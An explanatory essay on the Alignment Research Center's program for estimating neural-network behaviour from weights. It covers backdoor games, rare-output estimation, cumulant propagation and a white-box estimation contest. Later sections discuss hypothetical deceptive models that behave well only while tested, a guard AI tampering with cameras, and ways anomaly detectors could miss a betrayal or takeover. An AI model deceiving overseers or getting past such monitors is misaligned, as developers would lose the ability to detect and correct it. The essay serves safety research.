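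Before seeing the proof about √101, the estimator's best guess of its next estimate should be 90. If it expected to move to 91, it should have said 91 already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The requirement is:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

This requirement is modeled on the law of iterated expectations, a rule for averages in probability theory. A companion requirement is that an estimate's error should not be correlated with any other estimate based on the same arguments or a subset of them.

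Both requirements concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which creates two problems. A program could satisfy the equation with a special rule that recognises such questions and returns its current estimate. The equation also doesn't directly constrain the estimator on simple inputs, because even the simplest case includes the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version without self-reference. They called an estimator accurate if its errors average to zero over a specified family of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They tested this on two problems.

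In one problem, the estimator has to find the average product of many correlated variables with bell-curve distributions. This equals a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables have 654,729,075 such pairings. A natural estimate adds up the terms for only some of the pairings. Combining two of these partial sums accurately requires weights that depend on how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating the exact weights is #P-hard, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist. Approximate weights are easier to calculate, but their method for doing so can take exponentially long when the partial sums are nearly the same.

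The other problem is estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant without the minus signs. There are simple estimates based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. A weighted combination of these is accurate, but it can be negative for a matrix with no negative entries. The most natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the grand-total estimate. For a matrix whose two rows are both (2, 0), the row, column and grand-total estimates are 2, 0 and 2, so the combination correctly gives 0. But this method isn't accurate in the sense that Christiano and colleagues had defined.

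They concluded that accuracy was the wrong requirement, partly because the choice of problem family is arbitrary. They had no satisfactory replacement but still thought it plausible that one exists.

### Backdoors as a game

Two other papers from 2024 don't depend on a general estimator. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* defines backdoors through a game between an attacker and a defender.

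The attacker starts with a function f from a known class and receives a randomly drawn trigger input. The attacker then replaces f with another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either f and an ordinary input, or the altered function and the trigger, and has to say which. The class is defendable if the defender can almost always get this right.

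One defence is to run the function on many random inputs and train a new function on the outputs. The attacker will have changed almost none of those outputs, so the new function should behave like f. If it disagrees with the function being tested on the input in question, the defender reports a backdoor. This works because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the new function was likely to be wrong anyway.

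If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning. It is still impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how.

The obfuscation result matters for deceptive models such as Hilton's 2032 example because they have backdoors. It means that no efficient detector can protect every possible network in this game, so a successful method would need something more, such as information about how training produced the network. The random trigger also helps the defender, and a deceptive model's cue might not resemble a random draw.

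### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton studied a problem with a measurable answer, using transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one to four layers. Given a random text from a specified distribution, the model outputs the token (a word or part of a word) to which it assigns the highest probability of coming next. The task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular token that it almost never outputs.

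They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples from a distribution q that favours them, and corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution:

P(rare token) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if x produces the token, otherwise 0]

Suppose the true probability is one in a million. Ten thousand ordinary samples would have a 99% chance of never producing the token. If samples from q produce it half the time, ten thousand of them give about 5,000 examples, and weighting each by p(x)/q(x) corrects for sampling from q instead of p.

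The white-box method, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token. One version applies the presumption of independence directly by treating two parts of the internal state as independent, so 10,000 samples of each part can be combined in 100 million ways.

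Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. This was a mixed result for ARC, because looking inside the model helped, but importance sampling works by searching for bad inputs and doesn't explain the model's behavior.

Hilton still considers white-box methods more promising. The experiment is only limited evidence against this view, since a search can often find the inputs that make a small model pick a given token. If a model misbehaved only when SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turned its input into 256 zeros, no known search could find such an input. But someone who understood the model could treat SHA-256's output bits as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of misbehavior at 2⁻²⁵⁶, the same estimate that the 2022 paper gives for the function itself.

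A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), covers probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. It introduces a family of scoring rules, because underestimates can lead to missed failures and overestimates can cause false alarms. It also breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁸ is the product of eight one-in-ten chances.

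### The change of goal in 2025

By the end of 2024, ARC had not solved the main problem of the 2022 paper. It had produced backdoor theorems that hold whether or not anyone builds an estimator, and a rare-output problem on which others could compare methods.

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal. *Heuristic explanations*, part of Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, describes it as finding methods that predict a network's outputs and are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling.

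The goal probably changed because progress on the old one was hard to measure. When two ways of combining arguments disagreed, as they did for the permanent, researchers had to rely mostly on intuition to choose between them. Sampling provides a definite standard. With n random inputs, its typical error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the output across inputs. A method can also beat sampling without combining every possible argument about every mathematical expression.

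ARC has since expressed its hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which says that such a method always exists.

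## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

Under the matching sampling principle (MSP), an analysis of a network's weights only needs to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation, because much better accuracy is probably impossible for some networks. ARC expects that a method that always at least matches sampling would easily outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

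### Why structure can beat sampling

An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how large the gain could be. Suppose developers have a detector that reads a model's output and reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one random input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then:

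10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Seeing one catastrophe by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately in about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

Three million runs, a million for each condition, give only a rough estimate, because a million runs produce one success on average and none 37% of the time. With 100 million runs per condition, each estimate would be off by about 10% and their product by about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to be that accurate, so knowing the structure still reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 100 billion.

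The saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden link between them makes the true chance of a catastrophe 10⁻¹². That is a million times higher than the estimate, yet even 300 million runs would almost certainly not include a case where all three conditions held. Sampling at this scale can't confirm independence, so the reason to assume it has to come from the model's inner workings.

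### The matching sampling principle

M_θ(x) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Averaging it over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of ε² times its variance. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs and gives an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator G that does as well. G receives the weights, the tolerance ε and some "advice", written π, which is an explanation of the network's structure in a formal language. For every θ there has to be a π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, with which G meets three conditions:

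- It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
- It is mechanistic, which means that it works out the answer from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried.

The advice can be as long and unreadable as the network, because only the estimator uses it.

ARC illustrates the third condition with a network that takes n-bit inputs. A rough argument gives an average output of 0, but the estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Unless the advice contains a reason why the other inputs would also output 1, a mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred it tried and gives an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero.

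This version of the principle has a loophole, because the advice could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² · average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]

With 100 bits of context there are about 10³⁰ separate answers, far too many for the advice to list.

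ARC also has a "train and explain" version, because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. An explaining algorithm follows the training run and builds up the advice as the weights change, in about the same time as the training takes. If it took exactly as long, developers would spend twice as much to get a model with its explanation.

The estimator uses the advice without checking it. Suppose a training procedure tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An explainer that observed the training can report this, but there may be no short proof of it. ARC considered requiring the estimator to check the advice, but that would take extra time proportional to the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

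ARC's argument for the principle resembles the no-coincidence principle. For example, a rough argument might predict that a circuit with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1 has an average output of 0.5, when the true average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Given advice that only those ten bits matter, the estimator would try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average.

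If the estimator had time for only 512 combinations, it would count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement.

Nobody can currently prove or refute the MSP, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on its researchers' judgement of what counts. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. ARC therefore looks for special cases in which it can build an estimator and compare it with sampling.

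### How cumulant propagation works

The most developed case uses cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in its 2022 paper on heuristic arguments. The method uses statistics to describe a layer's activations, the numbers its neurons hold, across all possible runs of the network. It then uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer.

The statistics are cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activations are from one. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so their covariances are 0 and the calculation starts from a simple list of cumulants.

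**The matrix step.** Each neuron first adds up the activations of the previous layer, multiplied by its weights. If μ is the list of means, Σ the table of covariances and W the table of weights, then:

μ′ = Wμ and Σ′ = WΣWᵀ

This step is exact. For example, a neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two of the inputs gets a sum with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

**The activation step.** The neuron then applies its activation function. For ReLU, the mean and variance of this neuron's output are easy to calculate by hand. Its sum z follows a standard bell curve, so the mean output is:

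∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of z² is 1, and positive values of z contribute half of that, so the average squared output is 0.5. The variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

The approximation enters at the next layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron takes the output of one such neuron and subtracts the output of another, independent one. The result has mean 0 and variance 0.682, but it doesn't follow a bell curve, because both outputs are zero a quarter of the time. Treating it as a bell curve gives an estimated mean after a second ReLU of 0.399 · √0.682 ≈ 0.329. The true value is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers it to 0.313 (the third is zero by symmetry). The error is this large because the neuron combines only two outputs. In a network of width 256, each neuron combines 256 outputs, and a sum of many terms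 is much closer to a bell curve.

**Hermite expansions.** The method also has to calculate how two neurons vary together after the activation step. It does this by writing the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which start with 1, z and z² − 1 and are uncorrelated with each other under a bell curve. For ReLU:

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

If two neurons' sums have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is then:

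0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a wide random network of width n, ρ is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. The first term is then about 0.0156 and the second about 0.0003, so keeping only the first gives an error of about 2%. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and there the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances exactly and shorten the series only for pairs of different neurons. They make a similar adjustment at higher orders. When they removed this adjustment and one other, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

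A full description would need infinitely many cumulants, so the method uses only those up to some order K. At width 256 there are 256 means, 65,536 covariances (counting both orderings of each pair), 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. With K = 1 the method takes about as much compute as two runs of the network, and with K = 2 about as much as 900. Raising K is worthwhile if the error falls faster than the compute rises.

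### What Wu and colleagues proved

Wu and colleagues published their results in May 2026. They consider a multilayer perceptron with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/n and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over this input distribution. They then average the squared error over many random networks.

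Running such a network once takes time of order n², so sampling reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about their own algorithms:

- **Matching sampling.** The basic algorithm also reaches an error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε².
- **Beating sampling.** If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a second version takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of the width.

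Both theorems hold for a fixed number of layers as the width grows, and ε can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. They also require the activation functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe more work would remove this condition.

The proof depends on how quickly the cumulants shrink. Stopping at order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, and the basic algorithm's running time is of order nᴷ⁺¹. For a given ε, the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is no larger than ε². The faster version saves a factor of n in running time by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, without changing the answer. The theorems ignore constant factors, which depend on K and the number of layers, so they don't show how wide a network has to be before the algorithms have an advantage.

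### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

For width 256 and four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases their squared error was more than 100 times smaller. The gain from the compressed versions was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of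 1 to 10.

These gains are in counted operations, not running time. Wu and colleagues excluded operations that a better program could avoid, since their own code repeats many calculations. In running time, their algorithms still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but generally by less. They expect a better implementation to close most of the gap between the two measures.

In another test, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which are too few to give much information about events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% down to probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the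 probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, or about two in a hundred million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

One rival method estimated each neuron's mean and variance from samples and assumed its values followed a bell curve. It did worse because it ignored the third-order cumulants. This result is more favourable to ARC's approach than Wu and Hilton's earlier experiment on small language models, where searching for bad inputs worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. But the rare event here is an unusually large sum in a random network, which a few statistics can describe fairly well. A trigger hidden in a trained model may not show up in those statistics at all.

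**Training.** The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them in place of a sampled loss. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small "student" network, eight neurons wide, to copy a random "teacher" sixteen neurons wide. If A is an output of the teacher and B the corresponding output of the student, the loss is:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

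Cumulant propagation with K = 2 gives every term if we treat the two networks as a single network with a shared input. The student learned well without seeing any sample inputs, but ordinary training with similar compute per step did slightly better. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. The method's errors are also systematic, while the random errors of sampling tend to cancel out over many steps.

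The method's main weakness is that its error grows with the number of layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, raising K can even make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues believe a better mechanistic algorithm could avoid this, but they don't have one. It is still unknown, even for random weights, whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper.

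### Products of random factors

Before it worked on random networks, ARC tested the principle on the geometry problem of finding the chance that a random direction x in n-dimensional space makes an angle of 90 degrees or less with each of k other random directions. This chance is the average over x of a product of k factors, one for each of the k directions. Each factor is 1 if x is within 90 degrees of that direction and 0 otherwise.

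For two directions, the estimate can be compared with an exact formula. If they are 60 degrees apart, the chance is 1/3. Treating the two factors as independent gives 1/4. ARC's method replaces the first factor with a simple polynomial, multiplies it by the second factor, approximates the product with another simple polynomial, and repeats this for all k factors. Even with polynomials of degree 1, it gives 0.330 for the two directions. Higher degrees are more accurate but take more computation, so the method uses the highest degree that fits within the running time of sampling.

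The Alignment Research Center has since extended this approach to other problems that it can express as the average of a random product. One is the chance that random true-or-false values satisfy a random logical formula, which is a product because every clause must hold. Another is the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. ARC reports methods that compete with sampling on both.

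The randomness in these problems makes them easier to solve. When ARC published the MSP in 2025, it had no general solution for directions that are more likely to point one way than another, or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm. The result on matrix permanents is also about typical random matrices, so it doesn't remove the difficulties that ARC found in 2024 when it looked for a good way to combine estimates for any given matrix.

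### Trained networks

Training is a problem for cumulant propagation because the error analysis assumes the weights are independent random draws. After training, the largest cumulants may be of high order, and a method that drops them could miss most of what the network does.

In 2025 ARC began with the simplest trained case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights changes in training. Here the estimator uses the advice, which contains tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs. ARC believes that an algorithm could learn these tables while the network trains. To estimate the average output, the estimator must then add up an infinite series built from the tables. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can do this by brute force in the time allowed. ARC had made partial progress on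 the case where the layer is large but not enormous.

For networks in general, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part, which existing methods can handle. They leave the details to future work. ARC plans to start with good methods for untrained networks and adapt them to each step of training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained models that it says it can't yet explain. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* likewise describes good estimation for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". Tiny trained models test ARC's aims more directly than wide random networks do, because they take little compute to run many times, so anyone can check whether an explanation predicts their behaviour. The difficulty doesn't come from the models' size, so more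 computing power alone probably won't solve the problem.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The contest ARC runs with AIcrowd also uses random ReLU networks. Entrants submit a program that takes a network's weights and estimates each neuron's average output. Only the final-layer estimates count towards the ranking. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling. It also encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to see how much the models could contribute to a research problem with a clear score.

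Hardware gives no advantage, because a program called flopscope counts the operations that each entry uses. AIcrowd replaces an entry's answer with zeros if it goes over the budget for a network, which usually ruins the score. In Phase 1 the score for each network was:

mean squared error · max(0.1, share of the budget used)

Lower scores are better, and entrants could improve theirs by being more accurate or by using less computation. The final ranking depends on a rerun with networks that entrants haven't seen.

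| | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget per network (FLOPs) | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Each budget in the prize phases is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs, at two operations per weight. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists Phase 1 prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the best scores and $10,000 for an algorithmic contribution. Phase 2 doubles each prize. There are also small prizes for helpful feedback.

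The warm-up round tested the contest's systems, and its scores didn't count later. Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026 and had closed by mid-August. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best-performing methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". AIcrowd named no winners because the rerun was still in progress.

#### How the sampling entries worked

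One entrant, skibidi toilet (2026), describes a typical method in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*. The contest networks have no bias terms (constants added at each layer), so doubling an input doubles the output. The input's length therefore contributes only a known constant factor, and the program only has to average over directions. It runs the network on 66,048 directions, arranged so that their average is exact for any polynomial of degree 5 or less.

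The program also uses the weights. It calculates the first layer's means and the second layer's variances exactly, corrects the sampled values to match, and skips neurons that are almost always zero. In skibidi toilet's own tests on 100 new networks, it had a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ and used 41% of the budget. The version of cumulant propagation that skibidi toilet tested used three times the budget and had an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 28 times larger.

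Another entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), used the same arrangement of directions in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. On AIcrowd's public test networks, the entry's score was 4.2 times better than AIcrowd's reference score for plain sampling.

Whether such a method counts as sampling is debatable. ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method is whether it avoids random sampling, and apart from a random rotation, the directions here follow a fixed mathematical pattern. But the program still runs the network on a small set of inputs and uses them to represent all the others, and skibidi toilet calls it a sampling method. Wu and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale. For activation functions other than ReLU, they estimate some one-variable averages from 100 fixed points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic.

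#### Why cumulant propagation lost

The entrant jamesrahenry (2026) compared the published Phase 1 methods, with help from a language model, in *A technique census of Phase 1*. Sampling and its refinements had the best published results. Five entrants had separately found that methods based on means, covariances and higher cumulants stopped improving at an error well above what sampling could reach. One found that the error of ARC's third-order algorithm grew about 3-fold, then 8-fold, then 12-fold with successive doublings of depth, and that the algorithm was unstable with 32 layers. Wu and colleagues had reported the same weakness at depth.

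The census covers only methods that entrants chose to publish, and the leaders hadn't published theirs. Their errors on the public test networks were a few billionths, roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published result. That is close to the error in AIcrowd's reference answers, which come from about a billion samples per network. The leaders may have found a much better method, or their programs may partly have matched the random errors in those answers. A rerun on new networks should separate the two explanations. AIcrowd has the leaders' code but didn't describe individual entries. Its remark about sampling suggests that no mechanistic method had outperformed the other entries.

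#### What changed in Phase 2

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Entrants must now do all their calculations through flopscope. In the first phase they could use other software, which counted against their budget. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

The new networks have one layer for every 64 neurons of width, the same ratio as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues reported their main gains. If their conjecture about depth is right, cumulant propagation should be about as accurate on the Phase 2 networks as it was on those. But by Wu and colleagues' formula, the compressed version of their third-order algorithm would need about 9 × 10¹² operations for one of these networks, roughly four times the budget. An entrant would have to cut its computation substantially to win with it. Because the organisers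 chose the new shape to favour mechanistic methods, a win for one in Phase 2 would show less about deep networks than a win in Phase 1 would have.

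## Whether ARC's explanations could make advanced AI safer

ARC's best estimators predict the average output of random networks, which is still a long way from preventing a disaster. Winer's June 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center describes how its researchers hope to get there:

1. While a model trains, a program detects the structure that training adds to the weights.
2. The program turns this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
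3. The estimator works out how often the model would do something catastrophic on a given distribution of inputs.
4. The developers train the model to lower that estimate.

The number they want to lower is:

E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))]

Here x is an input drawn from the distribution D, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a detector that gives the probability that the output is catastrophic. ARC sees two main problems with running the model many times and averaging C. A model more capable than the detector could fool it, and if catastrophes are rare, sampling takes too long to find any. A good enough estimator would solve the problem of rare catastrophes. The detector's mistakes are harder to fix, though ARC believes its research can help with them too.

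The program has to follow the training because obfuscation, the obstacle in ARC's backdoor game, could make the finished weights unreadable. An analyst who watched the training could still record each piece of structure as it appeared. Suppose the model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. That fact would also go into the advice, so the estimate of catastrophe would account for it even if no human knew it. The most thorough reporter in ARC's vault example failed because it had no concept for the trick with the transistors, and this approach would avoid that failure.

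Few of the steps have results so far:

| What the plan needs | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights | Algorithms that beat sampling on wide, fairly shallow random networks; no general method for trained ones |
| Detecting structure and turning it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | A list of technical questions, with little work on them |
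| Deciding what behaviour to train towards | Very little recent work |
| Training against an estimate | One tiny network trained to copy a random one, with slightly worse results than ordinary training |

Winer acknowledges the gap in the second row. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. A million random digits have no description shorter than the digits themselves, but they contain no structure worth explaining, so the useful quantity is the length of the description that remains after setting the random part aside. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the whole training run. A longer program might produce them faster, so Winer suggests that the advice could be a series of programs,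 each longer and faster than the one before. He admits that many of these ideas are half-baked, and says that continued failure on toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

The estimator has to learn about real-world inputs from examples, because nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC accepts this because training shapes a model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world that way.

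In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator uses T samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the model's average output from the curve. Suppose the variance is 1, the mean is 0, and the model outputs 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average is 0.00135. Averaging the model's outputs on the T samples gives an expected squared error of about 0.00135/T, while estimating the mean first gives about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times smaller. This gain depends on the inputs following the bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than the curve implies, the estimate will be too low, and a small sample may not reveal the error.

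### Brute facts about the world

David Matolcsi, whose critical posts ARC recommends, was a researcher there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He now works at the European Union's AI Office and writes in a personal capacity.

Matolcsi's greatest worry concerns facts that a model has simply learned from its data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The reason is American political history, which is not in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to include the pattern as a brute fact. He asks what would then stop an explanation from including "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" as another brute fact. Such an explanation would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

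In 2025 ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining the important things. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If the score rewards deep explanations, the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it found any deception by the model.

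Mark Xu replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. By reducing the loss, gradient descent finds a workable balance between memorising facts and deriving them from general principles, without anyone specifying which facts to handle which way. Xu hoped that a search for explanations could find the same balance, and that it would not treat deception as a brute fact, because deception is something a model reasons its way to. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training teaches a model whatever improves its predictions, while ARC's search would have to explain deception reliably even when doing so improved no prediction and made nothing simpler.

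Christiano answered in 2026, after his return, by changing the plan. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aims to explain everything a computation does. For example, its estimator should predict how much losing the queen hurts a chess network's chances against a particular opponent. The search would no longer need to divide a budget among topics, because a single explanation, roughly as long as the list of weights, would cover all the learned structure. The estimator would find finer details by running longer.

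Under this plan, only facts about the outside world can be brute facts, and the search would prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, but the claim that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano therefore argues that no sensible learning method would adopt that claim as a basic fact about the data.

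This is a much clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but it has no experimental support. Christiano concedes that ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, and says this isn't currently ARC's main focus. He also grants that explaining everything makes the agenda look far more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it.

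Some brute facts are about other agents, as when people explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. If an explanation of why the vault's cameras show a diamond can say that a competent AI wants them to, it fits equally well whether the AI is guarding the diamond honestly or tampering with the cameras. The same problem arises if the guard builds another AI or hires people. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds. ARC would offer that AI the same techniques it offers human researchers, without promising that they would work for every later system.

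Matolcsi also raised the practical problem that a lab may keep refining a base model it trained years earlier. ARC's program would then have missed the beginning of training, and the lab might have to start over.

### Harmless novelty and faked cameras

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that look normal but have an unusual internal cause, needs a boundary between usual and unusual causes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks a diamond vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples. The AI guard builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. The cameras show the diamond because it is still there, but the way the AI protected it is new, so a detector could easily raise a false alarm. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar drill might trigger one. His colleagues agreed that false alarms would happen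 but expected them only in stranger cases.

A looser definition of "usual" could make the detector miss a real betrayal. Suppose a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour helps it gain power later. When it betrays its developers, it is still acting to gain power, so the detector might find nothing unusual. Hilton, replying to Matolcsi, listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most. He offered no solution but reported that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them.

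ARC did have one proposal for distinguishing tampering from honest novelty: a program could delete parts of a plan, predict the footage, and look for conflicts between cameras. If a dishonest guard carries out only half of a plan to fake two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Half of an honest plan may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will all show that it is gone.

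Matolcsi thought this was clever and raised several doubts:

- **Cost.** A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. He expected that an efficient search could get around this.
- **Delegation.** If the AI hires someone to fake all the cameras, deleting the hiring removes the whole scheme, so the cameras never disagree.
- **A thief who also tampers.** An honest guard may have to defend both cameras. Deleting half of its work leaves one camera faked, and the program accuses the guard. ARC accepted this weakness and had no fix.
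- **Relevance.** He couldn't see why heuristic arguments would be a particularly good tool for making these deletions.

ARC's older worry that some mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart applies here too. ARC illustrates it with Fermat's test for prime numbers, which picks a random a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which equals 3 · 11 · 17, for every choice of a. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and the test can't distinguish them. Better tests can tell 561 from a prime, but other pairs of mechanisms may not have such a test.

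Christiano has since suggested a different way to catch tampering. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he proposes asking the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins trying to take over. The method would fail if the takeover were so thorough that an investigation found nothing. To cover that case, ARC would have to define the diamond as whatever normally causes the pictures of it, which is essentially the problem it posed in 2021. Christiano says his ideas for doing this are "far from a complete story".

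### Triggers too rare to train against

ARC also intends to use explanations to estimate the probability of rare failures. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could do this well for a real model. He asks how often ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could reach that ending by so many unlikely routes that he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible.

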